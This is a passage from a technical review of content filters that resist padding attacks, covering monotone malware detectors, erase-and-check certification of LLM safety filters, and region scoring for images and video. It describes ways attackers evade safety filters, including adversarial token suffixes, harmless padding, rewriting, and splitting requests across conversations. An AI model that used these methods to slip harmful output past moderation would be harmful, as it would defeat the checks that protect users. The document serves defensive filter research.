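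Windows that start at every word avoid this problem. If a harmful passage stays in one piece, every window inside it is also a window of the padded text, wherever the passage ends up. The padded text therefore scores at least as high as the passage would alone, provided the passage is at least as long as a window. Starting a window only at every 64th word takes less compute but gives a weaker guarantee. With 128-word windows, any passage of up to 65 words fits inside one of them, but the rest of that window can be filler, which may lower its score.

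Even starting a window at every word doesn't help if the attacker inserts harmless sentences inside the harmful passage. The attacker has still only added words, but this changes existing segments as well as creating new ones. Jorgensen and colleagues' filters have this weakness. Herzog and colleagues point out that adding words to a segment of an email can still lower that segment's score.

The guarantee also fails when scores depend on the surrounding text. It partly holds for models that process text from left to right, because text added after a harmful passage can't lower the highest token score so far, although text added before the passage can.

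If the filter pools representations instead of scores, max pooling alone isn't enough. The final layer must also have no negative weights.

A length limit can also break the guarantee. Jorgensen and colleagues tested a compression-based spam filter that, by default, read only the first 2,500 bytes of each message. It seemed to resist good words unusually well, but they had put the good words at the end. When they raised the limit to 10,000 bytes, its recall under attack fell to 63%. A spammer who put the good words first could have pushed the advertisement past the limit. Raising the threshold for longer outputs is also unsafe, since an attacker could then evade the filter just by adding length.

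Finally, the quantities that the filter measures must not fall when someone adds content. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, prove a general version of the result: if every feature can only rise under the attacker's changes, and the classifier's score can only rise with the features, the attacker can't turn a "malicious" verdict into a "benign" one. Many common features don't meet the first requirement. For example, a byte histogram records the proportion of a program's bytes that have each value, and adding bytes of one value lowers the proportions of the others.

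They tested this with eight automated attacks on Windows malware. On a standard set of several thousand features, which includes such histograms, a monotone neural network withstood all the attacks on only 71.5% of the malware samples, compared with 82% for an unconstrained network. When the monotone network instead used 40 features chosen because attackers would find them hard to lower, no attack succeeded. A text filter that uses the proportion of alarming words in a passage would have the same weakness as the histograms, even with non-negative weights.

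Gimenez and colleagues also prove the converse, that any detector with this robustness is equivalent to a monotone classifier on some transformed features. The theorem doesn't help a designer find useful features, because the transformed feature could simply be the detector's own verdict.

### MalSets, a monotone detector for Android malware

The detector that Herzog and colleagues built, MalSets, is the most thorough test of this design. It treats an app as a bag of text strings, such as the names of the permissions it requests. The median app in their data has 199 strings. A general-purpose text encoder converts each string into a list of numbers, and a small network $\phi$ turns that list into 200 values. For each value, max pooling keeps the highest across all the strings:

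$$r_j = \max_{x \in S} \phi_j(x), \qquad f(S) = b + \sum_{j=1}^{200} w_j r_j, \quad w_j \ge 0.$$

The network scores each string on its own, so an added string can raise $r_j$ but never lower it. Since no weight is negative, the final score can't fall either.

The researchers used 224,965 apps from the Google Play store, about a tenth of them malware. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with 400 newly labelled apps, and reported results for 30 months from July 2022. Five simulated attackers could each add up to 100 slices of code from harmless apps to a malicious one. The weakest, Blind Random, picked slices at random. Informed Random picked only slices that would add something the detector could register. EvadeDroid kept a random slice only if it lowered the detector's score, and AdvDroidZero used the scores to guide a more organised search. The strongest,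 APG, had access to the detector's internals and always added the slice that lowered the score most. The researchers calculated each slice's effect on the features instead of building the modified apps.

The table shows how each part of the design affects the result. The F1 scores are for apps without an attack, and the other columns show the percentage of initially detected malware that each attacker made the detector miss.

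| Design | F1 | Blind Random | Informed Random | EvadeDroid | AdvDroidZero | APG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 49.5 | 76.8 | 99.4 | 30.2 | 100.0 |
| Set network with sum pooling | 40.9 | 66.1 | 97.1 | 95.9 | 61.1 | 99.9 |
| Set network with max pooling | 45.7 | 48.5 | 77.4 | 95.5 | 76.2 | 99.5 |
| Max pooling and text encoder, 10,000 known strings | 42.9 | 45.4 | 63.7 | 86.4 | 32.4 | 97.1 |
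| Max pooling and text encoder, all strings | 48.1 | 46.9 | 54.1 | 71.0 | 31.7 | 96.5 |
| Sum pooling and text encoder, all strings | 37.8 | 91.9 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 75.1 | 100.0 |
| MalSets (max pooling, all strings, monotone final layer) | 38.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| MalSets with sum pooling | 36.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Max pooling helped considerably against weak attackers. With the text encoder and all strings, replacing sum pooling with max pooling cut the success rate of Blind Random from 92% to 47%. It hardly affected APG, which still succeeded 96.5% of the time. Under max pooling, added content could not lower the values that indicated malware, but APG raised other values that the final layer weighted negatively. A monotone final layer prevented this completely.

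The zeros follow from the proof, so the experiment mainly confirms that the researchers implemented the design correctly. Only an experiment could show the drop in F1, which fell from 48.1 to 38.4, or by about a fifth.

Sum pooling with a monotone final layer was just as robust, because the network's 200 values are never negative, and adding non-negative values can't reduce a sum. It was slightly less accurate, probably because many weak signals can add up to a high score in a large harmless app.

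### Why monotone detectors lose accuracy

A monotone detector can't treat anything as evidence of harmlessness. If a harmless app contains every string in a malicious one, the detector must give the harmless app at least as high a score, so no threshold can catch the malware without also flagging the harmless app. Herzog and colleagues report that this conflict affects 32% of malware if the detector recognises only 10,000 strings, but 3% if it can use every string.

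MalSets still lost a fifth of its F1 score with all strings available, so direct conflicts can't be the whole explanation. Harmless features presumably also help in less clear-cut cases, as legitimate words do in email. The same problem arises in text filtering when a lesson for content moderators quotes a hateful post in full. If the post alone scores above the threshold, a monotone filter has to block the lesson too.

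Herzog and colleagues also compared monotone and unconstrained versions of three older kinds of detector. APG never evaded any of the monotone versions.

| Kind of detector | F1, unconstrained | F1, monotone | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 23% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 37% |
| Ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 65% |
| Max-pooled set network (MalSets) | 48.1 | 38.4 | 20% |

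The ordinary neural network loses the most because all its layers need non-negative weights. When the researchers constrained only its output layer, APG still evaded it every time, because added features could cancel malicious ones in earlier layers. MalSets needs the constraint only in its last layer, so the network that scores each string is unconstrained.

MalSets leads partly because it had more information. The older detectors used only the 10,000 strings chosen during training, while MalSets could use strings that first appeared later. With 100,000 strings, the monotone trees improved to 28.2, still about ten points below MalSets.

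Monotone malware detectors go back to at least 2018. Herzog and colleagues' review describes a detector from that year in which Incer and co-authors applied monotone trees to Windows programs and lost about 13% in detection rate. Another, by Fleshman and co-authors, allowed only non-negative weights, which stopped all evasion of their linear models and nearly all evasion of their neural network.

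Gimenez and colleagues also found that the constraint greatly reduced performance. With their 40 hand-picked features, the AUROC of gradient-boosted trees fell from 92.3% to 76.2%. They preferred an ordinary random forest on the same features, which had an AUROC of 94.6% and withstood all the attacks on 98.5% of samples. This is an attractive compromise, but it isn't a guarantee, because their attackers couldn't inspect the detector and had only 60 seconds for each attack. In Herzog and colleagues' tests, which used different features, APG evaded a random forest every time.

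Whether a guarantee is worth having depends partly on how common attacks are. Without an attack, the unconstrained version of MalSets was clearly better. Its F1 score fell to 2.3 when APG attacked it and it learned nothing from the attacks. In another test, where attacked apps could enter the monthly training data, the unconstrained detector recovered to 36.7, close to the 38.4 of MalSets. It reached only 30.3 if the attacker kept adding code until the app was also unlikely to be chosen for labelling. So retraining can replace much of the protection, as it did for spam, but only if somebody finds and labels the attacks.

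These results are at best a rough guide to how much performance a text filter would lose by having this guarantee. F1 combines missed malware with false alarms, and the comparisons don't hold the false positive rate fixed at a very low level, as an output filter would need to. A list of app permissions is also much more like an unordered set than text is.

### Testing whether a model treats harmless segments as an excuse

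The tests in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, modelled on software unit tests, can show whether a network has learned to treat a harmless segment as proof that the whole bag is harmless.

The simplest test uses artificial data. Each positive training bag contains between one and four positive instances. Each negative bag contains a decoy, which is very easy to recognise and never appears in a positive bag during training. A model can get every training bag right either by looking for positive instances or by calling a bag positive unless it contains the decoy. In the test data, the decoy appears in the positive bags instead of the negative ones. This doesn't affect a model that looks for positive instances, but a model that relies on the decoy labels the test bags backwards.

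Four of the five popular models tested, including the attention pooling of Ilse and colleagues, had an AUROC of 1.000 in training and 0.000 on the test. The fifth barely learned the training data, so its test result isn't informative. An older network that scores each instance separately and takes the maximum score got 1.000 on the test.

The test can reveal a violation, but passing it doesn't prove that a model is safe. One method passed with an AUROC of 0.998 even though it ignores the multiple instance assumption by design. A proof of monotonicity, by contrast, covers every possible addition.

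A developer could adapt the idea to text by adding the same polite closing line to every harmless answer in a training set, then to the harmful answers instead in a test set. A simpler test for a finished filter is to add harmless paragraphs to outputs it flags and see whether the scores fall.

Another of the tests makes a bag positive only if it contains two different kinds of instance. The network that takes the maximum of separate scores failed this completely, with an AUROC of 0.000, while attention pooling got 1.000. It might seem that resistance to padding rules out combining evidence from several segments, but it doesn't. Suppose $a(x)$ measures whether a segment names a dangerous compound and $b(x)$ whether it describes a procedure. The score

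$$f(S) = \min\Big(\max_{x \in S} a(x),\ \max_{x \in S} b(x)\Big)$$

is high only if the output contains both kinds of evidence, possibly in different paragraphs. It is also monotone, since added segments can't lower either maximum. The standard assumption is therefore stricter than a guarantee against padding requires.

### Checking every part of a text

A designer can also get a guarantee from an existing whole-text filter without changing its internals. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) do this in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* with a procedure called erase-and-check. They designed it for attacks in which someone adds a short string of often meaningless tokens to a prompt to make a model or filter misjudge a harmful request.

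The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt and on every version made by removing an allowed choice of tokens. It flags the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. Suppose the filter flags a harmful prompt $P$, and an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to it. If the procedure tries every way of removing up to $d$ tokens, one of the versions it checks is $P$, so it must flag the attacked prompt.

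In general, if $g$ is any filter and $T$ is a text, the score

$$f(T) = \max_{U \subseteq T} g(U)$$

can't fall when someone adds to $T$, because everything that could be left after erasing is still available. The filter $g$ can use context within $U$ in any way it likes, and needs no special pooling or non-negative weights.

Kumar and colleagues tested the procedure with Llama 2, a language model prompted to judge whether a text is harmful, and with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the task. Llama 2 flagged 92% of 520 harmful prompts, and DistilBERT flagged all 120 harmful prompts in its test set. Erase-and-check guarantees the same detection rates under attack, for additions up to the chosen length. Without it, 12 tokens chosen by an automated attack reduced DistilBERT's detection rate to zero.

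The procedure gives the filter many chances to raise a false alarm, but it raised few on short prompts. When the procedure removed up to 30 tokens from the end, the filter passed more than 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and more than 98% with DistilBERT. Llama 2's pass rate fell faster when the procedure could remove a block from anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT's fell less, probably because its training data included harmless prompts with tokens removed. Such training matters because erasing words can change the meaning of a text. For example, removing "never" from "never mix bleach with ammonia" turns a safety warning into a dangerous instruction.

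The number of checks depends on where the attacker can add tokens. If the added tokens all come at the end, the procedure needs only one check for each possible length, plus one for the full prompt. If the attacker can scatter them, the procedure has to try every combination. Allowing for up to six added tokens takes about 60,000 checks for a 20-token prompt and 1.3 billion for a 100-token prompt. In Kumar and colleagues' tests with DistilBERT, allowing for six scattered tokens took 28 seconds per prompt.

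Benign padding can add thousands of words, far more than this version can handle. If the harmful passage stays in one piece, with padding only before and after it, the filter needs to check only continuous passages. A text of 10,000 words has about 50 million of them. Checking only windows of one fixed length reduces this to about 10,000 and is equivalent to max pooling over windows that start at every word. A segment scorer can therefore be seen as a form of erase-and-check that needs less computation but covers fewer kinds of addition.

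Kumar and colleagues also tried faster versions that give up the guarantee. One checks a random selection of the shortened prompts. When it checked 30% of them, it detected more than 90% of attacks that appended up to 20 tokens. Another repeatedly removes the token whose removal makes the rest look most harmful, and it detected over 94% after nine steps.

Malware researchers have developed a different kind of guarantee with randomised smoothing, which generally classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and combines the verdicts. According to Herzog and colleagues, these guarantees can cover changes to a file's raw bytes, not just additions, but only up to a limited size. Kumar and colleagues got much stronger guarantees from erase-and-check than from a smoothing method. Erase-and-check has an advantage because it only has to stop harmful prompts from passing as safe, not safe prompts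 from being flagged as harmful. An attacker can still cause false alarms by adding something harmful to a harmless text.

### Rewritten, removed and disguised content

None of these guarantees makes a filter better at recognising harm. Llama 2 missed 8% of Kumar and colleagues' harmful prompts without any attack, and the guarantee doesn't cover those. Adding content can't lower a monotone filter's score, but a harmful passage that scores below the threshold on its own may still score below it with harmless padding.

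Adding segments can never lower a monotone filter's score, so removing them can never raise it, and an attacker can try to evade the filter by leaving content out. Malware authors can remove only so much, since the program still has to work. Someone who wants dangerous instructions can often leave out more. They could ask for a procedure without the compound's name, if they already know it, or get the steps in separate conversations. A filter that scores each output separately can't combine evidence across them.

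Rewriting replaces a segment, so the new set no longer contains all the original segments and the proof doesn't apply. The window probe of Kramár and colleagues missed few padded attacks but many rewritten ones. An attacker can rewrite a text in many more ways than a program, because the text only has to make sense to its reader, while the program has to run.

A designer can extend the guarantee to some disguises that are known in advance. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of an attacker who replaces one Windows function, CreateFile, with an equivalent called CreateFileEx. This lowers the first function's count and raises the second's, but a feature that counts both together doesn't change. Their ERDALT system learns combinations like this from examples of attacks. It withstood all the attacks on 96% of samples, compared with 82% for an ordinary network, and its AUROC was slightly higher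 (93.0% against 91.6%).

A text filter could do something similar by removing extra characters between letters, or decoding common ciphers, before it scores the text. Padding could not then hide a passage that the filter recognises after this step. But the designer has no list of equivalents for a metaphor that the attacker has just invented.

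## What do crowded images and long videos show about scoring regions?

Image filters that score regions tend to catch more small, recognisable harm than filters that score only the whole picture. The evidence is less direct than for padded text, because few researchers keep a harmful object fixed while adding scenery around it. Region-based systems also tend to differ from whole-picture filters in other ways, such as having better training labels. Video classifiers trained only with labels on whole recordings can find the important moments fairly well, though the standard test footage contains no deliberate padding.

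### Why small objects disappear from a whole-image score

Many image classifiers accept pictures of only one size, so a program has to shrink larger pictures first. The network in *Pornographic Image Recognition via Weighted Multiple Instance Learning* (Jin, Wang and Tan, 2019) takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. Suppose a photograph 4,000 pixels wide shows a bystander whose jacket has an extremist symbol 80 pixels wide, which is easily large enough to recognise. Shrinking the whole photograph to 224 pixels wide reduces the symbol to between four and five pixels. If the program instead cuts out a 500-pixel square around the symbol and shrinks that, the symbol is about 36 pixels wide.

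Many networks also average their features over a grid of positions before the final layer (mean pooling). With a grid of 49 positions, a symbol that affects only one contributes about 2% of the average. Mean pooling therefore dilutes a small object just as it dilutes a short passage.

The training images can make the problem worse. A search for pictures of a weapon mostly finds ones in which the weapon fills the frame, and a network trained on those may not recognise the same weapon at a tenth of the size. Jin and colleagues cropped their training images so that the explicit content always appeared at a similar scale. Their filter was less accurate without this step.

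### A pornography filter built from regions

Jin and colleagues explicitly designed their filter as multiple instance learning. Annotators drew boxes around body parts and sexual acts in 33,000 training images, and a program cut about 100 crops around the boxes in each image. Crops that covered more of a box got more weight in training. In use, the filter scores 11 regions: the whole image, five crops with two thirds of its width and height, and five with half. Each set of five comes from the four corners and the centre. The filter blocks the image if it classes any region as pornographic.

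This table compares the filter with four alternatives that the researchers built. The first two columns of figures are percentages from a test on 100,000 pornographic and 100,000 normal images. The last column is mean average precision, a ranking measure where 1 is perfect, for stills from a separate collection of videos.

| Method | Pornographic images caught | Normal images passed | Score on the other collection |
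|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image network | 88.2 | 93.7 | 0.874 |
| Body-part detectors | 92.3 | 52.5 | 0.870 |
| Region network, ordinary training | 95.7 | 95.0 | 0.878 |
| Regions, unweighted multiple instance training | 94.2 | 95.8 | 0.860 |
| Regions, weighted multiple instance training | 98.2 | 98.5 | 0.975 |

On the main test, all three region networks caught more pornography than the whole-image network and raised fewer false alarms. But they had learned from the boxes, and the whole-image network hadn't, so some of their advantage may come from better labels. On the other collection, only the weighted region network was clearly better than the whole-image network. The one with ordinary training was barely better, and the unweighted one was slightly worse. Dividing the image into regions is evidently not enough if the network hasn't learned to score them well.

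The weighted filter caught 97.5% of the pornographic images at a false positive rate of 1%. That was a strong result in 2019, but Cunningham and colleagues compared their text classifiers at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

The body-part detectors looked for the right objects but did badly because they used too little of the surrounding image. They flagged nearly half of the normal images and did especially badly on people in bikinis and other scanty clothing. *Detecting sexually explicit content in the context of the child sexual abuse materials (CSAM)* (2024) also concluded that a body-part detector couldn't be the only classifier. Intimate body parts often take up a small area of an image, which is a reason to score regions, but many harmless images, such as photographs of nudist beaches, contain nudity without any sexual context.

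### Zooming in on details

*VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent system that uses general vision-language models, which take both pictures and text as input. The system first sharpens the image and enlarges its longer side to 2,048 pixels. One program then lists the objects in the image, and another draws boxes around them. The system enlarges each boxed region and places it beside the full picture, with lines connecting the two. The model checks whether the region breaks a given rule, and it also checks the whole image. If it finds no violation, it describes the objects, their actions and any symbolism, and checks those descriptions too. The system blocks the image if any check finds a violation.

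On 1,000 pornographic and 1,000 neutral images, VModA with the open model MiniCPM-V missed 0.3% of the pornography, while Microsoft's commercial filter missed 3.1%. The precision figures imply that both had a false positive rate of about 7%, so the comparison is close to fair. Bao and colleagues report that the images that only VModA caught included some with small bloodstains or small explicit areas.

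The gap was much larger on 300 frames from videos of school bullying, many of them from surveillance cameras that didn't centre the people involved. VModA flagged between 73% and 95%, depending on the underlying model, and the best commercial tool flagged 41%. On 1,305 images of blood, VModA flagged 88% to 97% and the best commercial tool 83%. Neither set contains harmless images, so the false positive rates are unknown, but VModA seems to flag more in general. On protest photographs with a violence rating of zero, it flagged between 8% and 30%, compared with at most 4% for the commercial tools. Some of these photographs contained aggressive text or racist symbols, so not all flags were mistakes.

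It's also unclear how much of the benefit comes from zooming in. On the pornography test, the full framework raised MiniCPM-V's accuracy from 49% to 96%, but most of the model's errors without the framework were refusals to judge the image. LLaVA, which hardly ever refused, improved only from 89.6% to 90.2%. GPT-4o improved from 92.7% to between 96.7% and 98.5% (the reported accuracy doesn't quite match the reported precision and recall). All of these gains also include the effects of sharpening, repeated questioning and written descriptions. Bao and colleagues found that zooming in caught some harmful images that earlier checks had passed, but checking the whole image again might have caught some of them too.

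### Words and documents inside images

Image generators can now draw legible text, including offensive text that filters trained on scenes often miss. In *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025) had five generators draw pictures containing insults, slurs and explicit terms. One filter for unsafe scenes flagged 6% to 16% of the pictures, depending on the generator, and another flagged 27% to 46%. A program that extracted the text and passed it to a text classifier flagged 50% to 91%.

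The same text classifier flagged all of the words when it received them as plain text, so the remaining misses came from errors in drawing or extracting the text. Some of these misses may not matter, because the generator may have garbled the slur beyond recognition. FLUX drew text best, so its results are the most informative. The two scene filters flagged 16% and 46% of its pictures, and text extraction flagged 91%.

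These failures probably happened mainly because the scene filters couldn't read, rather than because of dilution. The filters had learned to recognise nudity and violence, so enlarging the words would do little to help. Text extraction works better because it finds one kind of region and gives it to a suitable classifier. It still fails on misspelt words that a person would recognise as offensive, and on phrases whose meaning depends on the picture. For example, "yellow fever" is a disease on a hospital sign, but beside a picture of certain people it can be a sexual remark about their race. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), which describes an image filter from Google, lists harm from combining a picture with overlaid text as outside the filter's scope.

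The problem has become more serious now that image generators can draw whole diagrams, forms and screenshots. *FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu et al., 2026) tested filters on 500 generated images that would help someone do harm, such as forged records and illustrated guides to dangerous actions. Five dedicated filters flagged between 1.6% and 44% of the images when given only the image. Llama Guard 4 flagged 14.6% from the image alone and 43% when it also received the user's prompt.

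Lowering the threshold may not help much. *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) tested ShieldGemma and the moderation systems of OpenAI and Amazon on generated images in five categories of harm, and reported that the systems' weaknesses persisted at every threshold.

Zhu and colleagues got much better results by splitting the question into parts rather than splitting the image. They list five ways an image can support harm, such as fabricating evidence or imitating an authority. For each one, a model checks whether the image has relevant content, whether the harm is substantial and whether the visual design supports it. The system flags the image if all three conditions hold for at least one of the five. This raised recall from 62.6% to 90.8% with GPT-5.4, and from 49.8% to 80.4% with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B. Neither model flagged any of the 200 harmless images,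 but with a sample of that size the actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

This is another form of pooling. The system takes the weakest of three answers for each kind of harm and then the strongest of the five results, so evidence for one kind of harm can't cancel evidence for another. But every check covers the whole picture, and the system makes an exception for context that neutralises the harm. This exception means the filter isn't monotone, and an attacker might be able to get a forged document through by captioning it as a training example.

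### Tile size, overlap and missed regions

The simplest way to divide a picture is to cut it into square tiles. As with text, a boundary can split an object unless the segments overlap. If each tile is $w$ pixels wide and a new one starts every $t$ pixels, every object up to

$$w - t$$

pixels wide fits inside at least one tile. The same holds for height.

Sixteen 512-pixel square tiles placed edge to edge cover a 2,048-pixel square image, but they split any object that crosses a boundary between tiles. Starting a tile every 384 pixels in each direction takes 25 tiles and keeps every object up to 128 pixels across whole in at least one tile. Starting one every 256 pixels takes 49 tiles and raises that limit to 256 pixels. The extra tiles require more computing time and create more chances for a false alarm.

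The 11 regions Jin and colleagues use are a coarse version of this. Any object up to a third of the picture's width and height fits inside one of the two-thirds crops. However, the smallest crops only double an object's size, so the 80-pixel symbol from the earlier example would still be only nine pixels wide. Jin and colleagues say their typical misses are pictures that show very little of a body part.

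Smaller tiles enlarge objects more, but they also remove context. To preserve context, Jin and colleagues made their training crops two to three times the size of the boxed content. A version without the extra context did very poorly on normal images. They also trained on crops that contained only part of the harmful content, which should help with objects split by a tile boundary. A sensible design therefore uses tiles of several sizes and includes the whole image as one of them. Its highest score is then at least as high as the whole-image score, so at the same threshold it catches any harm that the whole-image scorer would catch.

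Instead of dividing the image into tiles, VModA uses region proposals, in which a program chooses the parts of the image to examine closely. This saves computation when a picture is mostly sky, but a region that isn't proposed never gets a score. If the proposals include the harmful region 90% of the time and the classifier flags 95% of the harmful regions it receives, the regional check catches at most 85.5% of the harm. Jin and colleagues rejected standard proposal methods because they look for objects, and the crops they wanted (a body part together with its surroundings) aren't objects in the usual sense. A wound, a gesture or a threatening arrangement of people could cause the same difficulty.

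Attackers can also exploit region proposals. If a system examines only the 20 most prominent regions, a picture full of brightly coloured market stalls could push the harmful region out of the list. Max pooling would then miss it, just as a text filter with a length limit misses harmful text that padding has pushed past the limit. A fixed grid of tiles doesn't have this weakness, because its coverage doesn't depend on the content.

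VModA also shows each region beside the whole picture, so innocent surroundings could make the model more lenient, as with any contextual scoring.

### Collages and picture stories

Regional scoring seems ideal for collages because they are already divided into panels. Scoring each panel separately should find any that is harmful on its own. Recent tests have mostly examined collages whose panels are harmless individually and harmful only in combination.

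*Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (Lv, Cui and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three pictures, of scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down, that together suggest a suicide. On 287 harmful and 287 harmless sets of images, GPT-5.4 caught 75.6% of the harmful sets when it received the images separately in one request. When the researchers joined each set into a single picture, it caught 58.5%, and its false positive rate rose from 6.3% to 10.1%. Because both kinds of error increased, a different threshold can't explain the change. Joining the images probably lost some detail or blurred the boundaries between them. Four commercial filters, which accept only one image at a time, caught between 10% and 30% of the joined sets.

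Keeping the images separate therefore helped GPT-5.4, but this isn't evidence for scoring each image alone, because the model still judged the whole set together, which it had to do to find this kind of harm. Lv and colleagues also trained an eight-billion-parameter model to name the important objects in each image and explain how they relate. This model caught 92% of the harmful sets, with a false positive rate just under 10%.

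Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, found a smaller difference between the two formats. They tested stories of two to five panels, each of which looks ordinary although the sequence expresses a hateful stereotype. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite flagged 66.7% of 969 hateful stories when the panels were joined into one picture and 67.5% when they were separate. Its false positive rate was 3.1% with joined panels and 0.2% with separate ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged slightly fewer hateful stories with separate panels. LlavaGuard, a dedicated filter, flagged none of the joined hateful stories.

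A filter that scored each panel alone and kept the maximum would miss nearly all of these stories at any threshold, because the researchers wrote every panel to be harmless by itself. More context helped most. Leng and colleagues had a model monitor all the prompts in a session before each new panel, and it caught 97.3% of the hateful stories with a false positive rate of 1.8%.

However, scoring the whole output doesn't solve the problem by itself. *Distributed Implicit Harm* (2026) tested models on videos whose harmful meaning is spread across several parts. Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised 17.9% of the harmful videos without guidance and 44.3% with a list of the types of harm to look for. GPT-5.4 recognised 11.2% without the list and 14.5% with it. Both models passed at least 97% of the harmless videos.

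### Finding the important moment in a long video

Surveillance video is the closest visual counterpart to padded text, because hours of ordinary footage may contain a few seconds of violence. In *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018) say they were the first to treat detecting such events as multiple instance learning. They collected 1,900 videos, totaling 128 hours. Half contain one of 13 kinds of event, such as fighting, arson or a road accident, and half are normal. The training videos are labeled for whether they contain an event but not for when it happens. Annotators marked start and end times only in the test videos.

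Training compares one video of each kind. If $a_i$ are the segment scores in a video with an event and $n_i$ those in a normal video, the loss is

$$L = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \max_i a_i + \max_i n_i\Big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (a_i - a_{i+1})^2 + \lambda_2 \sum_i a_i.$$

The first term pushes the highest score in the event video above the highest score in the normal one. If these scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the term equals 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7, and it reaches zero only when the gap is at least 1. Training concentrates on the highest-scoring normal segment because it is the most likely to cause a false alarm. The second term discourages sudden jumps in score between neighbouring segments, since real events last for a while. The third keeps most scores low, since real events are usually short.

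Sultani and colleagues cut every training video into the same number of segments, so a short event can still be diluted in a long video. With 20 segments, each segment of a two-minute video lasts six seconds, and a six-second assault can fill one of them. In a two-hour video, each segment lasts six minutes, and the same assault fills less than 2% of one. Later systems mostly avoid this by using short clips of fixed length. *Adaptive Multi-Granularity Temporal Modeling for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (Li and Xiao, 2026), for example, uses 16-frame clips.

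The dataset, UCF-Crime, became a standard test. Researchers usually report frame-level AUROC, on which random guessing would score 50%. The table gives results from several papers.

| Method | AUROC on UCF-Crime frames (%) |
|---|---|
| Conv-AE, trained on normal videos only | 50.6 |
| GCN-Anomaly | 81.1 |
| RTFM | 84.3 |
| Li and Xiao (2026) | 87.2 |
| DeSC (2026) | 89.4 |
| π-VAD | 90.3 |

The result for π-VAD comes from a comparison in *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026). All the methods from GCN-Anomaly onward learned from labels on whole videos, which are enough to teach a network roughly where an event happens. The older method that learned only from normal footage did no better than chance.

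These scores are less useful for judging how well the networks would work as safety filters, because AUROC covers every possible threshold. Li and Xiao also report that their model raised false alarms on 0.54% of normal frames, compared with 1.05% for an earlier method, UR-DMU. A filter that blocks any video with a flagged frame could still reject a much larger share of normal videos.

The recent papers disagree with Sultani and colleagues about how to combine clips during training. Li and Xiao criticise the common practice of averaging the $k$ highest scores, because an event may last for one clip or hundreds and no single $k$ suits both. They instead weight each clip by its similarity to a representation of the whole video. This resembles attention pooling, and padding could weaken it, since a long stretch of normal footage would dominate that representation. However, they use the weights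 only in training and judge individual clips afterwards. The clip scores can still depend on the surrounding footage, because each clip's features draw on the rest of the video.

*Decoupled Sensitivity-Consistency Learning for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes DeSC, which trains one part of the system to detect sudden changes and another to give consistent scores throughout an event. Training the parts separately and then combining them gave 89.4%, compared with 86.2% for training them together. Overlapping windows at test time contributed only about 0.2 points to the 89.4%.

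Finer division doesn't always help. *Weakly-Supervised Spatiotemporal Anomaly Detection* (2026) tried to locate events within the frame as well as in time and got an AUROC of 63%, compared with about 82% for its baseline. The two systems differ in more than how they divide the video, so the result doesn't show that dividing the frame is a mistake. But dividing the frame makes learning harder, because the model has to learn both the right moment and the right part of the picture from one label for the whole video.

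### Clutter without an adversary

These benchmarks contain plenty of irrelevant material, but nobody put it there to defeat a classifier. Sultani and colleagues removed edited videos, pranks and compilations from UCF-Crime. An attacker would probably pad a video by editing it or combining it with other clips, so a good score on UCF-Crime is weak evidence that a classifier resists deliberate padding. Bao and colleagues likewise studied images that people had posted online, and assumed simple evasion tactics.

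Crowding can also hide an object in a way that has no equivalent in padded text. If a person steps in front of a knife, the knife's pixels are no longer in the picture. In a baggage X-ray, a blade's outline can merge with the circuits of a laptop behind it. No tile then contains a clear view of the object, so the pooling rule makes no difference and the guarantee for monotone filters doesn't apply, as with rewritten text. Training on partly hidden objects, a second camera angle, or another frame of the video may help.

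Padding a generated image usually leaves fewer pixels for the harmful part, because image generators normally produce a fixed number of them. A language model, by contrast, can write a harmful paragraph in full and then add 10,000 harmless words. In an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, a square diagram that takes up 5% of the area is only 229 pixels wide, which is too small for more than a few lines of readable text. A filter with tiles at full resolution receives the same 229 pixels as the user. Regional scoring should therefore work best against detailed instructions, which have to stay large enough to read, and less well against hate symbols, which people can recognise at a much smaller size. In video, an attacker can avoid this limit by surrounding a ten-second harmful clip with an hour of harmless footage, which leaves every frame of the clip unchanged.

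## What does segment scoring miss when harm depends on context?

A filter that scores each segment alone misses harm that appears only when a reader puts several segments together or knows what the user asked. It also wrongly flags passages that the surrounding text makes harmless. Scoring segments in context can reduce both kinds of error, but it lets padding lower the scores again.

### Where the standard assumption fails

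Some properties, including harm, can depend on a combination of segments. Foulds and Frank (2010), in *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions*, give the example that a picture shows a beach if it contains both sand and water, since either one alone could belong to another scene, such as a desert or the open sea. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) uses two test collections, SIUO and part of HoliSafe, that pair a safe picture with a safe question so that the two together can lead to an unsafe answer. Max pooling of separate scores misses such combinations, and it would also miss the harm in the picture stories whose panels are each harmless alone.

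Other outputs are harmful only as answers to a particular question. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on an open output filter, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) point out that "Sure, here is the recipe" can't be judged without knowing what the user asked for. The reply is harmless if the user wanted a pancake recipe.

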